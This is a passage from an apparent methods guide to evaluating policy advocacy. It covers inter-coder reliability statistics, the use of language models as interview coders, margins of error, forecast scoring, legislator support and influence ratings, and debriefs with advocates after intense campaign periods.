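Pₒ is the share of transcripts on which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them finds a mention. Suppose that, before settling their differences, the two coders of the 90 transcripts both found a mention in 25 and both found none in 58. Coder A alone found a mention in 4, and coder B alone in 3. They agree on 83 of 90, so Pₒ is 0.92. A found a mention in 29 transcripts and B in 28, so the probability that both would find one by chance is (29/90) × (28/90), or 0.10, and the probability that neither would is (61/90) × (62/90), or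 0.47. Pₑ is therefore 0.57, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.82.

Kappa falls when one answer is rare, even if the coders are just as careful. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give an example in which two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on whether 53 of them were fit for breeding. Almost all the dogs passed, and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that about half passed, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. They suggest reporting agreement on each answer separately, alongside kappa. The vets' agreement was 94 percent on passes but only 22 percent on failures. An evaluator should report these separate figures for any frame that only a few respondents use.

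Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that allows more than two coders and missing codes. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) uses Krippendorff's conventional thresholds, under which 0.80 or more is reliable and 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions. Kappa and alpha are both simplest to use if coders mark each frame as present or absent, because a respondent can give two causes and ordinary kappa assumes one category per answer. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* offers a variant of kappa for answers with several codes.

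High agreement does not rule out bias, since two coders can make the same mistake. For measuring change, it matters whether mistakes are equally common in both waves. If coders in both waves miss 10 percent of real mentions and record a false mention in 10 percent of the transcripts without one, a true rise of 20 percentage points will look like 16. Errors that differ between waves can make a rise appear when there was none. A coder who is right about 86 of the 90 transcripts is 96 percent accurate, but if all four errors are false mentions in the second wave, they add 8 points to the measured rise. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the same point about coding by language models, which can badly bias an estimate even at 95 percent accuracy if their errors are related to what the researcher is studying.

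### Language models as coders

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can apply a written codebook to a transcript in seconds. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on interviews with mathematics teachers. *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello, 2025) tested two models on transcripts from physics education. The table also covers three studies already mentioned.

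| Study | What the models coded | Models with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marston and colleagues | Main need in 150 synthetic interview answers | α of 0.81 to 0.92 for 32 of 46 model configurations; as low as 0.17 for the others | α 0.94 |
| Kunjar and colleagues | Whether an article was mainly about mpox | κ 0.88 (Claude Sonnet 4) | κ 0.97 |
| Kunjar and colleagues | Which of seven frames it contained | κ 0.63 (Claude Sonnet 4) | κ 0.84 |
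| Nakamura and colleagues | Seven political science tasks on which humans agreed more | α 0.47 to 0.64, except for the oldest of 13 models | α 0.61 |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Seven on which humans agreed less | α 0.29 to 0.44, with the same exception | α 0.28 |
| Tang and colleagues | Four themes in 60 interviews | κ 0.49 to 0.61 with refined instructions, 0.36 to 0.43 without | Experts scored by consensus |
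| Borse and colleagues | Four themes in transcripts | κ above 0.6 on three, moderate on one | Not compared |

Both models and people are better at spotting a topic than at identifying a frame. Whether models match human coders depends on which coders they are compared with. Kunjar and colleagues' two coders scored 0.57 on frames in their first round, slightly below Claude, but reached 0.84 after discussing their differences. The three doctoral students in Nakamura and colleagues' study had no training and no discussion, so the models had a lower standard to meet.

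That study included models as recent as GPT-5.5, but none averaged above 0.64, apparently because the codebooks were unclear. When the researchers rewrote one codebook with explicit rules for mixed cases, agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Tang and colleagues similarly found that asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.60 when they had first refined the instructions against human-coded transcripts, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.36 when they had not. An evaluator will probably gain more from a clearer codebook than from a better model.

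Marston and colleagues' results are the most encouraging, but they come from short invented answers to a single question. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers and was also one of the models tested, and the study came from a company offering AI-assisted coding. Bellwether transcripts are longer and messier. In Tang and colleagues' study, the transcripts that GPT-4.1 coded entirely correctly were shorter on average than the rest, so length itself may cause errors. If so, and if second-wave interviews run longer than first-wave ones, the model's errors will differ between waves.

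Evaluators should also avoid counting how many times a respondent brings up an issue. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) reports two runs of GPT 5.2 on 23 interviews about research data. The runs agreed perfectly on whether each of three topics was present. But the model found 40 or 41 mentions of consent procedures, while the original human coding found 28 in a larger set of 30 interviews.

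Switching models between waves amounts to switching coders. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) had eight models code 668 workplace interviews. Repeated runs of one model, using a codebook it had written, agreed at 0.76 to 0.92 on average, while different models sharing a codebook agreed at only about 0.69. An evaluator who used one model in 2026 and its successor in 2029 could mistake a difference between the models for a change in opinion. As with human coders, the remedy is to have one model code both waves together, in shuffled order. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) did this with transcripts from a treatment group and a control group, and the researchers then checked the models' codes themselves.

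An evaluator can also pick a result by choosing the model and prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reran 37 published coding tasks with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of hypotheses, and the error rate for classifying frames exceeded 65 percent in some set-ups. By choosing among models and a few paraphrased prompts, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94 percent of the false hypotheses. Stronger models have appeared since, and honest mistakes have probably become less common, but an evaluator can still try several prompts and keep the most flattering result. The evaluator should therefore fix the model and prompt, along with the codebook, before the second wave.

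In the same study, 100 human-coded texts protected against false positives better than 100,000 coded by models. A bellwether study seldom has many more than 100 transcripts, so people can code all of them. A model is still useful as an additional coder. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree mostly on texts that people also disagree about, so running several models is a cheap way to find the transcripts that need discussion. If the interviews are confidential, the evaluator can run an openly available model on a private computer. One such model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.87 with its reasoning mode on and 0.73 with it off in Marston and colleagues' test.

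### The margin of error on a rise

In the invented study, the share of respondents naming preschool rose from 20 percent (8 of 40) to 40 percent (20 of 50). For two independent random samples, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = √[(0.2 × 0.8)/40 + (0.4 × 0.6)/50] = 0.094

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the interval for the 20-point rise runs from about 2 to 38 points. The data are compatible with a doubling of attention or with almost no change. The result is also fragile, because the lower end of the interval drops slightly below zero if the coders reclassify one of the 20 second-wave mentions.

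The formula is valid only if the evaluator drew each wave at random from a large population, one respondent's answer does not affect another's, and the coding is right. Bellwether studies violate the first condition by design, and the interval does not account for the resulting error. If a friendlier group agreed to talk in the second wave, preschool's share could rise by 20 points even if nothing had changed in the state capital. Interviewing more such people would narrow the interval without correcting the error. Respondents who work in the same office or read the same newsletter may also name the same issues, in which case 50 interviews contain less information than 50 independent ones.

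The formula assumes a large population, but there may be only 100 people in the state whose posts qualify them. Interviewing 40 or 50 of them therefore leaves less to chance, and with random selection the interval would narrow to about 6 to 34 points. An evaluator with a hand-picked sample can still publish the interval as a rough guide to how far luck alone could move the figure, as long as the report also shows who was invited and who accepted in each wave.

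### Subtracting a comparison issue

Suppose the evaluator also tracked water policy, which the advocates did not work on, and that it rose from 6 of 40 respondents (15 percent) to 12 of 50 (24 percent). Preschool rose by 20 points, 11 more than water. If the two issues are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is 12.5 points and the interval runs from about −14 to 36 points. Because the interval includes zero, the evaluator cannot conclude that preschool gained more than water did. For an 11-point difference, excluding zero would take about five times as many respondents in each wave, and few states have that many bellwethers.

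The true interval is wider still, because a respondent who names preschool has only two of the three places left for other issues. Mentions of preschool and water therefore tend to move in opposite directions, which makes the gap between them vary more. If no respondent named both, the interval would run from about −17 to 39. The evaluator can allow for this by scoring each respondent 1 for naming preschool but not water, −1 for naming water but not preschool, and 0 for naming both or neither. The extra rise is the change in the average score, and the spread of the scores gives the correct standard error.

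Competition between issues can also bias the estimate. If everyone names exactly three issues, the percentages add up to 300 in every wave, so a 20-point rise for preschool means the other issues fall by a combined 20 points. This may make water's rise smaller than it would otherwise have been, and subtracting that smaller rise would overstate how much preschool gained beyond the general trend. Using several comparison issues is safer than using one, and the evaluator should name them before the second wave, because afterwards it would be easy to choose an issue that had fallen.

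### The same people or new ones

Re-interviewing the same people measures change more precisely, but new respondents have not been alerted by an earlier interview. An evaluator can roughly estimate the difference in precision. Suppose 40 people take part in both waves, and the number naming preschool rises from 8 to 16, or 20 percentage points. If 6 people named it both times, 2 only in the first wave and 10 only in the second, the confidence interval for the rise is about 4 to 36 points. With two separate samples of 40 and the same totals, the interval would be about 0 to 40 points. The evaluator would need about 62 new people in each wave to match the precision of the repeated interviews.

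But if the first interview led 3 of the 32 respondents who had not named preschool to name it the next time, that interview accounts for 7.5 points of the 20-point increase. This bias favours the advocates, and a larger sample does not reduce it. New respondents are therefore usually better for measuring unprompted mentions. Repeated interviews are easier to defend for the later questions, such as how likely adoption is, because by then even a new respondent knows the topic.

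Re-interviewing the same people shows whether they changed their minds, while interviewing a new sample of current office-holders also captures change that came from an election. That matters if the goal is to learn what the people now in power care about. The choice between the designs may depend on how many of the first respondents have left their posts.

A mixed design re-interviews some people and adds new ones who hold comparable positions. Comparing the two groups' second-wave answers gives an estimate of how much the first interview alerted people to the issue. With 25 people in each group, the margin of error is about 27 percentage points either way, so the comparison would detect only a very large effect.

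### Scoring forecasts of adoption

One of Coffman and Reed's questions is how likely a policy is to be adopted in the next five years. The answers can be scored later only if the interviewer asks for a probability, because "fairly likely" can mean 55 percent to one person and 80 percent to another. The evaluator also has to define adoption beforehand. Otherwise, people could disagree about whether California's 2010 law, which covered only some four-year-olds, counted as universal preschool.

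The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the state adopted the policy and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose a bellwether gives four policies 70, 20, 40 and 10 percent chances of adoption, and the state adopts the first and the last. The squared gaps are 0.09, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.81, which average 0.275, slightly worse than always saying 50 percent. Without the last policy, the average would have been much better, at about 0.10.

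The usual rate of adoption is a better benchmark than 50 percent. If that rate were 40 percent, as it was over about four years for the Washington issues that Berry and colleagues studied, someone who knew nothing about any particular bill and forecast 40 percent every time would score 0.24. Bellwethers show skill only if they score lower than that.

A handful of policies cannot show whether bellwethers forecast well. A skilled forecaster who always says either 80 or 20 percent, and is on the right side four times in five, has a long-run Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. Over five policies, however, she has about a 26 percent chance of scoring worse than 0.25, while someone who chooses between 80 and 20 by tossing a coin has about a 19 percent chance of scoring better. A 95 percent interval around her expected score would exclude 0.25 only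 after about 28 unrelated policies. Asking 40 bellwethers about the same policy does not help much, because all their forecasts depend on one outcome. Policies in the same state may also be related, since a budget crisis could make them all fail together.

An evaluator who wants to test bellwethers' foresight should therefore ask about a dozen or more bills in each wave, including some with a one-year horizon so that results arrive sooner. Forecasts for only one or two policies are still worth reporting as a record of what insiders expected, and a change in the average forecast between waves shows whether they think adoption has become more likely.

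## Rating policymakers' support and influence

An evaluator who learns that bellwethers give a policy a 40 percent chance of adoption still does not know which legislators oppose it. Policymaker ratings address this by having advocates score each legislator. According to Coffman and Reed, the Harvard Family Research Project devised the method because the usual indicators of support, such as counts of bills, cosponsors and votes, seemed inadequate. Congress has passed most of its laws without a recorded vote, and a legislator who wins over colleagues during budget talks may do so without any public record. Advocates often hear about such things while lobbying, and the ratings draw on that knowledge.

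The method began with a campaign to change one state's policy. Every year, advocates rated all members of both legislative houses. They also rated county superintendents, sheriffs and big-city mayors in the communities where they were campaigning. The evaluators added each person's party, district, committees and gender to the data to see where support was growing.

### The three scales

At least three to five advocates score each policymaker's support and influence, then rate their confidence in those scores. Coffman and Reed would prefer more advocates.

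| Score | Support | Influence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No evidence of any word or action in favour. Includes opponents | Meets none or one of six criteria | A guess from third-hand or unreliable information |
| 2 | Has expressed a favourable view, perhaps only in private | Meets at least two | A fairly informed guess from more than one source, though the information may be vague or hard to verify |
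| 3 | Occasionally acts for the issue beyond voting, in public or behind the scenes | Meets three or four, or sits on a key committee | Direct contact with the policymaker, or a trusted and reliable source |
| 4 | A well-known champion who regularly leads on the issue | Meets five or six, holds a formal leadership post, or chairs a key committee | (The scale stops at 3) |

The six criteria for influence are majority-party membership, expertise on the subject, seniority, a reputation for exercising power, a seat on a key committee, and a formal leadership position.

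The support scale measures activity more than voting intentions. A legislator who will reliably vote for the bill but do nothing else for it scores only 2. A bill can therefore pass with a few champions and many legislators who score 2, so an average support score of 2.2 does not mean that it lacks votes.

Some of the definitions overlap. A first-term member of the minority party who sits on the key committee meets one criterion, which would give an influence score of 1, but the committee seat alone is enough for a 3. Direct contact with a policymaker earns the highest confidence score, but so does the contact in Coffman and Reed's example of the lowest, where a legislator under pressure to be positive professes to "love the issue" in a small meeting with advocates. Before scoring begins, the evaluator should specify that the higher influence score applies and that a polite remark does not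 justify high confidence. Rating confidence in support and in influence separately also helps, because some evidence of influence, such as who chairs a committee, is public.

### Group ratings and averages

Advocates can discuss each policymaker until they agree on a score, or they can score separately and have the evaluator average the scores. Discussion is better when one person knows something the others do not. If a lobbyist met a senator last week and four colleagues are relying on old impressions, averaging gives the lobbyist's score only a fifth of the weight. But in a discussion everyone may defer to the campaign director, and the agreed score does not show who objected.

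Averages can also hide disagreement. Scores of 2, 2, 3 and 3 average 2.5, and so do scores of 1, 1, 4 and 4. In the second case, the advocates either have different information or are reading the scale differently, and the evaluator needs to find out which.

For a group rating, the evaluator should record each advocate's private score before the discussion, the agreed score, the evidence that changed people's minds and any remaining dissent. For an average, the evaluator should record every individual score, with the rater's confidence and source. The source matters because five scores based on the same rumour from the same aide are only one independent observation.

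As a compromise, advocates can score privately, share their evidence, and then score privately again. *ROMPER* (Grant and Smart, 2024) describes a longer online process of this kind, in which experts rate policies and comment over three rounds.

Keeping the individual scores also lets the evaluator estimate how much the result depends on who did the rating. Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin propose bootstrapping for surveys that ask experts where political parties stand. To apply it to policymaker ratings, the evaluator draws a new panel of the same size at random from the actual raters, allowing the same person to be picked more than once, then recalculates the average and repeats this many times. If the averages vary widely, a different set of advocates might well have given a different answer. With three raters, the minimum, only ten distinct panels are possible, so the estimate is crude.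 The evaluator can also use the agreement measures for interview coders here.

A policymaker's average support rating can change just because the raters have changed. Suppose four advocates rate a legislator's support at 2 and a fifth, who tends to rate generously, rates it at 4, so the average is 2.4. If the fifth advocate leaves and her successor gives a 2, the average drops to 2.0. The evaluator should calculate change only from the ratings of people who took part in both waves.

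### Opponents and people with no known position

Coffman and Reed's lowest level of support covers both opposition and silence. If a campaign persuades a hostile committee chair to stop fighting its bill, the chair's score therefore stays at 1, even though this change may be the campaign's most valuable achievement of the year.

Campaigners' own scales often avoid this problem. Healthcare-NOW's *Legislator Scoring System*, written for supporters of single-payer health insurance, gives hostile legislators 1 and neutral ones 2, with three levels of support above them. RESULTS's *Champion Scale Tool* (2024), from an American anti-poverty organisation, runs from −1 for an opponent to 4 for a champion. The two scales' levels are not comparable. Healthcare-NOW puts a current cosponsor at its second-highest level, while RESULTS lists a promise to cosponsor under the lowest of its four levels of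 support.

The neutral level still mixes different kinds of people. Healthcare-NOW defines it as not being on the record, and RESULTS calls it "neutral-uninformed." Advocates need to treat a legislator who has studied the bill and cannot decide differently from one who has never heard of it, and neither should get the same score as someone whose views the advocates do not know. Party leaders in Congress separate some of these groups when they poll their members before a vote. *Growing the Vote* (Evans, 2011) lists their usual categories as yes, leaning yes, undecided, leaning no and no, plus a separate one for members who gave no usable response.

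An evaluator could score active opposition as −2, quiet opposition as −1, no position as 0, and Coffman and Reed's three levels of support as 1 to 3. The evaluator would record "not known" without a number. Combining "not known" with all scores below 1 gives the original lowest level, so the new scores can still be compared with earlier waves.

Healthcare-NOW also requires every score above neutral to rest on a measurable act that campaigners can ask for. Outsiders can then check the scores, but the scores no longer count private help, which was the reason for asking advocates. An evaluator can record one score based on public acts and another based on everything the raters know. Both should cover a fixed period, such as the past year, because otherwise a legislator who once spoke against the policy could never become neutral.

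### Combining support with influence

Coffman and Reed recommend calculating a composite score but do not give a formula. One possibility is the average support of all the policymakers, weighted by influence:

Index = Σ(support × influence) / Σ(influence)

In this invented example, an election changes who holds power but nobody changes position.

| Legislator | Support, both years | Influence before | Influence after |
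|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The index falls from 32/12, or 2.67, before the election to 25/13, or 1.92, after it, while plain average support stays at 2.2. A and B lost their majority in the election, and A also lost a committee chair. Those advantages passed to D and E.

The fall in the index matters to the campaign because the policy's prospects have worsened, but it is a poor measure of the campaign's work, since the advocates lost no supporters. To separate changes in support from changes in influence, the evaluator can recalculate the second wave with the influence scores from the first. Suppose that D, now powerful, also moves from 1 to 2 on support. The published index falls from 2.67 to 2.23, but with the old influence scores it rises to 2.83. The advocates can report a gain of 0.17 from the change in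 support and a loss of 0.60 from the change in influence. If the election has also replaced some members, the evaluator should calculate the gain only for those who stayed and describe the newcomers separately.

A simpler composite, the average of support multiplied by influence, gives a powerless champion (4 × 1) the same score as a powerful opponent (1 × 4). It also rises when an opponent gains power, because every score is positive, whereas the weighted average correctly falls.

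Weighting by confidence as well would be a mistake. Advocates probably know friendly legislators best, so the index would lean towards them. It is better to use the confidence scores to check how much the index depends on guesses. If B's score of 3 was a guess and the true score could be 2 or 4, the index before the election lies between 2.42 and 2.92, a range wider than the gain from D's conversion.

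Any index that combines support and influence ratings treats the step from saying nothing to commenting favorably as equal to the step from helping occasionally to leading. A table that counts legislators at each combination of support and influence avoids this assumption and shows advocates whom to approach next.

### How evaluators have adapted the method

Stachowiak and colleagues, at the consulting firm ORS, describe three applications in which they modified the method. Their lessons cover the scales, the rating process and the products made from the results, and they include attempts that failed as well as ones that worked. In the original method, as they describe it, an evaluator leads the advocates through the ratings. This seems better than having advocates run the session themselves, because the evaluator can ask for the evidence behind a score that everyone in the room wants to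 believe.

Few other evaluators have published their experience with the method. Gienapp and Stachowiak, also of ORS, said when they recommended the brief that nothing further had been published about the method since Coffman and Reed introduced it. Cabaj (2024), in *Evaluating Advocacy for Developing, Adopting and Implementing Public Policy*, still lists it for a Canadian foundation's grantees as a way to track changes in political will.

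A related approach scores what policymakers do instead of what advocates think of them. Devlin-Foltz and Molinaro's *Champions and “Champion-ness”* describes a scorecard of observable actions developed at the Aspen Institute. Aylward's *Week 45* reports how the aid organisation CARE used one to follow members of Congress whom it had taken to see projects abroad. CARE gave each kind of action points, with more for organising a hearing than for asking helpful questions at one, and multiplied the points by how often the member did it. Aspen staff added information from hearing transcripts and media reports, then graphed each member's activity before the trip and in four-month periods after it.

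The scorecard gives policymakers points for public actions, but how many points an action earns is a matter of opinion, and the CARE director in charge of the scorecard called the scoring subjective. The scores also reflect power as well as support. A committee chair will tend to score higher than an equally committed junior member because only the chair can call a hearing.

CARE once used a scorecard to lobby a congresswoman who had been very active just after her trip and then lost momentum. It showed the graphs to her chief of staff, and she went on to cosponsor a relevant bill. This was good advocacy, but her later scores partly reflect the scoring itself. Showing private ratings to the legislators being rated would be riskier, because legislators seldom like learning that a lobbyist has rated them "not at all supportive," and the sources behind a score may include their own staff. The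 evaluator should agree at the start who may see individual scores, and publish only totals.

### Testing ratings against later votes

An evaluator can test a rating of support against the policymaker's later behaviour. Votes are the obvious way to distinguish a 1 from a 2, while cosponsorship, speeches and amendments are better tests of the higher levels, which require more than a vote. Only acts after the rating date count, so if the advocates gave a legislator a 3 because she had cosponsored the bill, that cosponsorship cannot confirm the rating.

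The evaluator should choose the test votes in advance. Kisaalita (2020) studied more than thirty years of scorecards from Americans for Democratic Action, the American Conservative Union and the National Education Association, and found that the groups' choice of votes reflected their own political motives. Advocates who chose the votes afterward could easily pick ones that made their ratings look accurate. Each vote also has to match what the advocates rated. In *The Data Archive*, Evans linked most of the questions that House leaders polled to a recorded vote. The others usually had no match because the House never voted directly on the matter as polled.

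The accuracy of advocates' ratings means little without a benchmark, and party is the natural one. Suppose advocates rate 40 legislators' support for a bill, and the evaluator treats a rating of 2 or more as a predicted yes vote. The ratings prove correct for 33 legislators, or 83 percent. But 22 of the 40 belong to the party backing the bill, and predicting a straight party-line vote would have been correct for 34. Any special knowledge the advocates have should show in their predictions of who will break with their party. They expected 11 legislators to do so, and correctly identified five of the six who did, but the other six they named voted with their party.

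Party whips, the legislators responsible for gathering their colleagues' votes, also judge legislators' support, but in much better conditions than advocates do. In the House system that Evans describes, assistant whips put specific questions to members of their own party and report the answers to the whip. Members answer candidly only if they trust the leaders to keep their replies private. Evans notes in *Whip Counts* that leaders usually poll members within days or even hours of the decision. Advocates who rate legislators once a year, on an issue rather than a specific motion, will probably be less accurate.

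Even whips' counts differ from the final votes. In *Preferences, Partisanship, and Whip Activity in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Burden and Frisby (2004) compared how Democrats told their whips they would vote on 16 bills in the Congress of 1971–72 with how they then voted. Of those who switched, two-thirds moved in the direction the leaders wanted and one-third moved against it. Burden and Frisby take this as evidence that leaders changed members' minds. That seems right, since random errors would not favour one side so clearly unless most of the doubtful members had started out against the leaders.

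This also complicates the test of advocates' ratings. When a legislator rated 1 votes yes, the rating may have been wrong, or the campaign may have won her over since then. Rating legislators again shortly before the vote reduces the ambiguity. If the advocates had already raised her rating to 2, they at least noticed the change before her vote made it public.

Predicting individual votes well also doesn't guarantee predicting the result. The New Republic's *EMMER FUDD* criticises Tom Emmer, the Republican whip, for unreliable vote counts when his party had a one-vote majority in the House. With a margin that small, a count that is 99 percent accurate, wrong about two of some 217 Republicans, can still get the outcome wrong.

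### Checking rated influence

For influence, an evaluator can compare the ratings with a legislator's record of moving bills. Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States*, calculated 80,344 effectiveness scores for members of 97 state chambers, using about 1.8 million bills from 1987 to 2018. They followed bills through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the chamber and enactment. At each stage they worked out what share of the chamber's bills belonged to each legislator, counting a commemorative bill as 1, a substantive bill as 5 and a substantive bill that made the news as 10. The score is

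Effectiveness = (N / 5) × sum of the legislator's five shares

where N is the number of legislators, so the average in every chamber is 1. In a chamber of 50, someone with 4 percent of the weighted bills at every stage scores 2.

The results suggest that Coffman and Reed's criteria deserve unequal weights. Other things being equal, committee chairs scored 0.51 higher than other members, and majority-party members scored 0.37 higher than the minority. A seat on a budget or rules committee added only about 0.10, and each extra term of service added 0.03. Coffman and Reed give 3 out of 4 for a seat on a key committee alone, which seems high. That score may still be right for a campaign whose bill is before the committee, because a seat there could matter more for one issue than for a member's overall output.

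Formal position predicts an individual's effectiveness score only weakly, since all the posts and personal characteristics in the model together explained 13 percent of the variation. Comparing advocates' influence ratings with effectiveness scores is therefore most useful among people with similar posts. Across all members, the two measures will agree to some extent because both favour chairs and the majority party. If advocates also give higher ratings to the more effective of two ordinary majority members, they are probably recognising something other than formal position.

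Bucchianeri and colleagues also compared their scores with rankings of North Carolina legislators based on surveys of insiders. The scores explained about half the variation in the rankings. Some of the rest may be the insiders' error, but some is influence that bill records miss, such as a party leader's work behind the scenes. The scores also leave out obstruction, which is a major omission for an advocacy evaluator. A committee chair who quietly blocks other people's bills may have an ordinary effectiveness score and still be the most important person in the legislature. A low score is therefore a poor reason to lower an opponent's influence rating.

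The criteria need adjusting for each state. Bucchianeri and colleagues found a strong majority-party advantage in Arizona, Iowa and Ohio, and a much smaller one in New Hampshire, Texas and Louisiana. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2026), the research group that produces the scores, also says in its guide for new state legislators that the power of leaders, committees and parties differs significantly between states. According to the Center, minority Republicans in Oregon's 2023–24 session sponsored 116 (30 percent) of the 383 laws that began as bills sponsored by senators of either party, so an evaluator there who discounted the minority would miss some useful allies.

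### Raters with a stake in the result

Advocates who rate policymakers' support are also reporting on their own success. Those hoping for another grant have a reason to score support low at the start of a campaign, to leave more room for improvement, and high at the end.

Honest advocates can produce a false rise too. The lowest support score means "no evidence" of support, and advocates gather evidence over a year of lobbying. If they meet six legislators for the first time and learn that all six have favoured the policy for years, those legislators' scores go from 1 to 2. In a chamber of 50, this raises average support by 0.12, although none of the six has changed their mind. The evaluator can correct for this by asking for the date of the evidence behind every increase. If the evidence predates the first wave, the first score was too low and needs revising.

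Clear definitions reduce careless ratings more than self-serving ones. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy*, a reply to Teles and Schmitt's case for trained judgement, warns that people pay too much attention to what is recent, emotionally striking or familiar. It recommends scoring against a defined scale, which it says makes ratings more consistent over time and between evaluators. But an advocate who wants to show progress can usually interpret a definition such as "occasionally takes action" favourably.

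The best remedy is to add raters from outside the campaign, such as statehouse reporters, former legislative staff, or lobbyists who work on other issues. They will know less about private conversations, so their scores may be consistently lower. This matters little if the evaluator tracks changes in each group's scores separately. If the advocates report a rise of 0.5 and the outsiders 0.4, the rise is fairly credible even if the advocates' scores are always higher. If the outsiders report no change, the evaluator should identify which legislators account for the difference and ask the advocates what they know about them.

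Opponents of the policy can be biased as outside raters. They have no wish to flatter the campaign, but they may exaggerate support for a bill to alarm their donors and raise money against it. Even if both sides agree that support has surged, an evaluator should still ask someone who gains nothing from the answer.

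## Debriefing advocates after an intense period

A yearly rating can show that a committee chair has moved from 1 to 2, but it leaves out the meetings and phone calls that came before. The advocates who took part know about those, but they are hardest to interview when the most is happening. Innovation Network, an evaluation firm in Washington, ran into this problem in 2006 and devised the intense-period debrief in response.

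### Immigration reform in 2006

The firm was evaluating the Coalition for Comprehensive Immigration Reform, an alliance of trade unions and immigrant, grassroots and religious groups. The coalition wanted Congress to create a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, among other changes. The Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation based in Bermuda, supported both the evaluation and the campaign. Morariu, Athanasiades and Pankaj (2015) report in *Advocacy, Politics, & Philanthropy* that Atlantic supplied $3 million of the coalition's $4.5 million budget for its first 18 months, and expected no opportunity for legislation before 2006.

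The opening came on 7 April 2006, when senators introduced a bipartisan bill. That spring, hundreds of thousands of immigrants and their supporters marched in cities across the country, and new groups competed to lead the movement. The bill passed the Senate, but the House and Senate never agreed on a final version.

Jennifer Bagnell Stuart of Innovation Network described the evaluators' difficulties in a 2007 article for the Harvard Family Research Project. To spare busy staff, they had planned to rely heavily on media coverage, legislation, polls and records of field activities. Once the window opened, they also followed many meetings and conference calls and read hundreds of emails, but interviewing the coalition's leaders was "unthinkable." Afterwards everyone in the campaign was exhausted. The evaluators had a lot of material, but little of it covered what coalition members and policymakers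 had said to each other privately. They therefore wrote a protocol for questioning the key people shortly after an intense period.

### Running a debrief

The evaluator and the campaign first agree on what counts as an intense period. Innovation Network did this with a small advisory group from the campaign, which also helped the evaluators anticipate such periods. The safest definition is based on outside events, such as the introduction of a bill or a committee vote. If the campaign calls for a debrief only when a period has felt intense, it will probably hold none about the opportunities it failed to notice.

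The definition also needs an end point. The legislative opportunity in 2006 was expected to last three to six months, so an evaluator who waited for it to close could have been asking in September about a conversation in April. A floor vote or a recess is a reasonable moment for a first debrief.

Nobody can predict these dates, so Bagnell Stuart recommends keeping an evaluator on standby. The budget therefore has to cover standby time as well as interviews.

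The evaluator then chooses participants at different distances from the decision makers. In a coalition like this one, these might be the lobbyists who spoke to Senate staff, the leaders who decided what the coalition would accept, and the organisers who brought people to the marches. The lobbyists can describe the private conversations, while the organisers can say when they heard about a decision and what reason they were given, which may differ from the lobbyists' version. According to Morariu and colleagues, the coalition's grassroots groups and its better-connected members were in the same room but "not quite speaking the same language."

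Coffman and Reed give five sample questions. The follow-ups in the second column are suggestions.

| Question, in brief | What the evaluator should press for |
|---|---|
| What events triggered the period? | Dates, and when the speaker first heard |
| How did the organisation decide on its response, who was responsible, and how did its partners find out? | Names, and the options it rejected |
| Which parts of the response worked well, and which could have been better? | What the speaker saw or heard that supports this view |
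| What was the outcome, and was it positive or negative? | For whom, since a compromise can please one member and dismay another |
| What insights might inform future strategy? | A specific change, and who will make it |

None of these questions directly covers private contact with policymakers, although that was the gap that prompted the method. An evaluator should add one that does: who in government did you speak to, when, and what did each of you say?

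LFA Group's *Advocacy Evaluation Mini-Toolkit* (2013) describes a version of the debrief that advocates run themselves. Its questions include a useful one about which outcomes they hoped for and did not get. Another question, about what they did to help open the policy window, assumes that they did something. A self-run debrief is cheap, and many groups may have no alternative. In *Effective Advocacy Evaluation* (2009), Morariu and Brennan report that only 17 percent of 211 advocacy organisations surveyed had ever worked with an outside evaluator. However, everyone taking part in a self-run debrief has a stake in how events are described.

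LFA Group also recommends that advocates log their activities every day or two, with brief comments. People who wait a month have to reconstruct events from calendars, emails and "(dim) memories." The evaluator can compare the log with what people say in the debrief.

The write-up has to be quick, because the coalition may need it before the next vote. An evaluator could circulate a two-page summary marked "unverified" within a week and verify the details afterwards.

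### Group discussion or separate interviews

Innovation Network found that the choice between individual interviews and a group discussion depended on what the coalition was doing. In spring 2006 the coalition was on the offensive, supporting a Senate compromise known as Hagel-Martinez, and its members were divided and uncomfortable with each other. Bagnell Stuart concluded that evaluators would get more candid answers in individual interviews at such times. By late summer the House and Senate were deadlocked, and the coalition was on the defensive but more united, so a group discussion was likely to be comfortable and informative.

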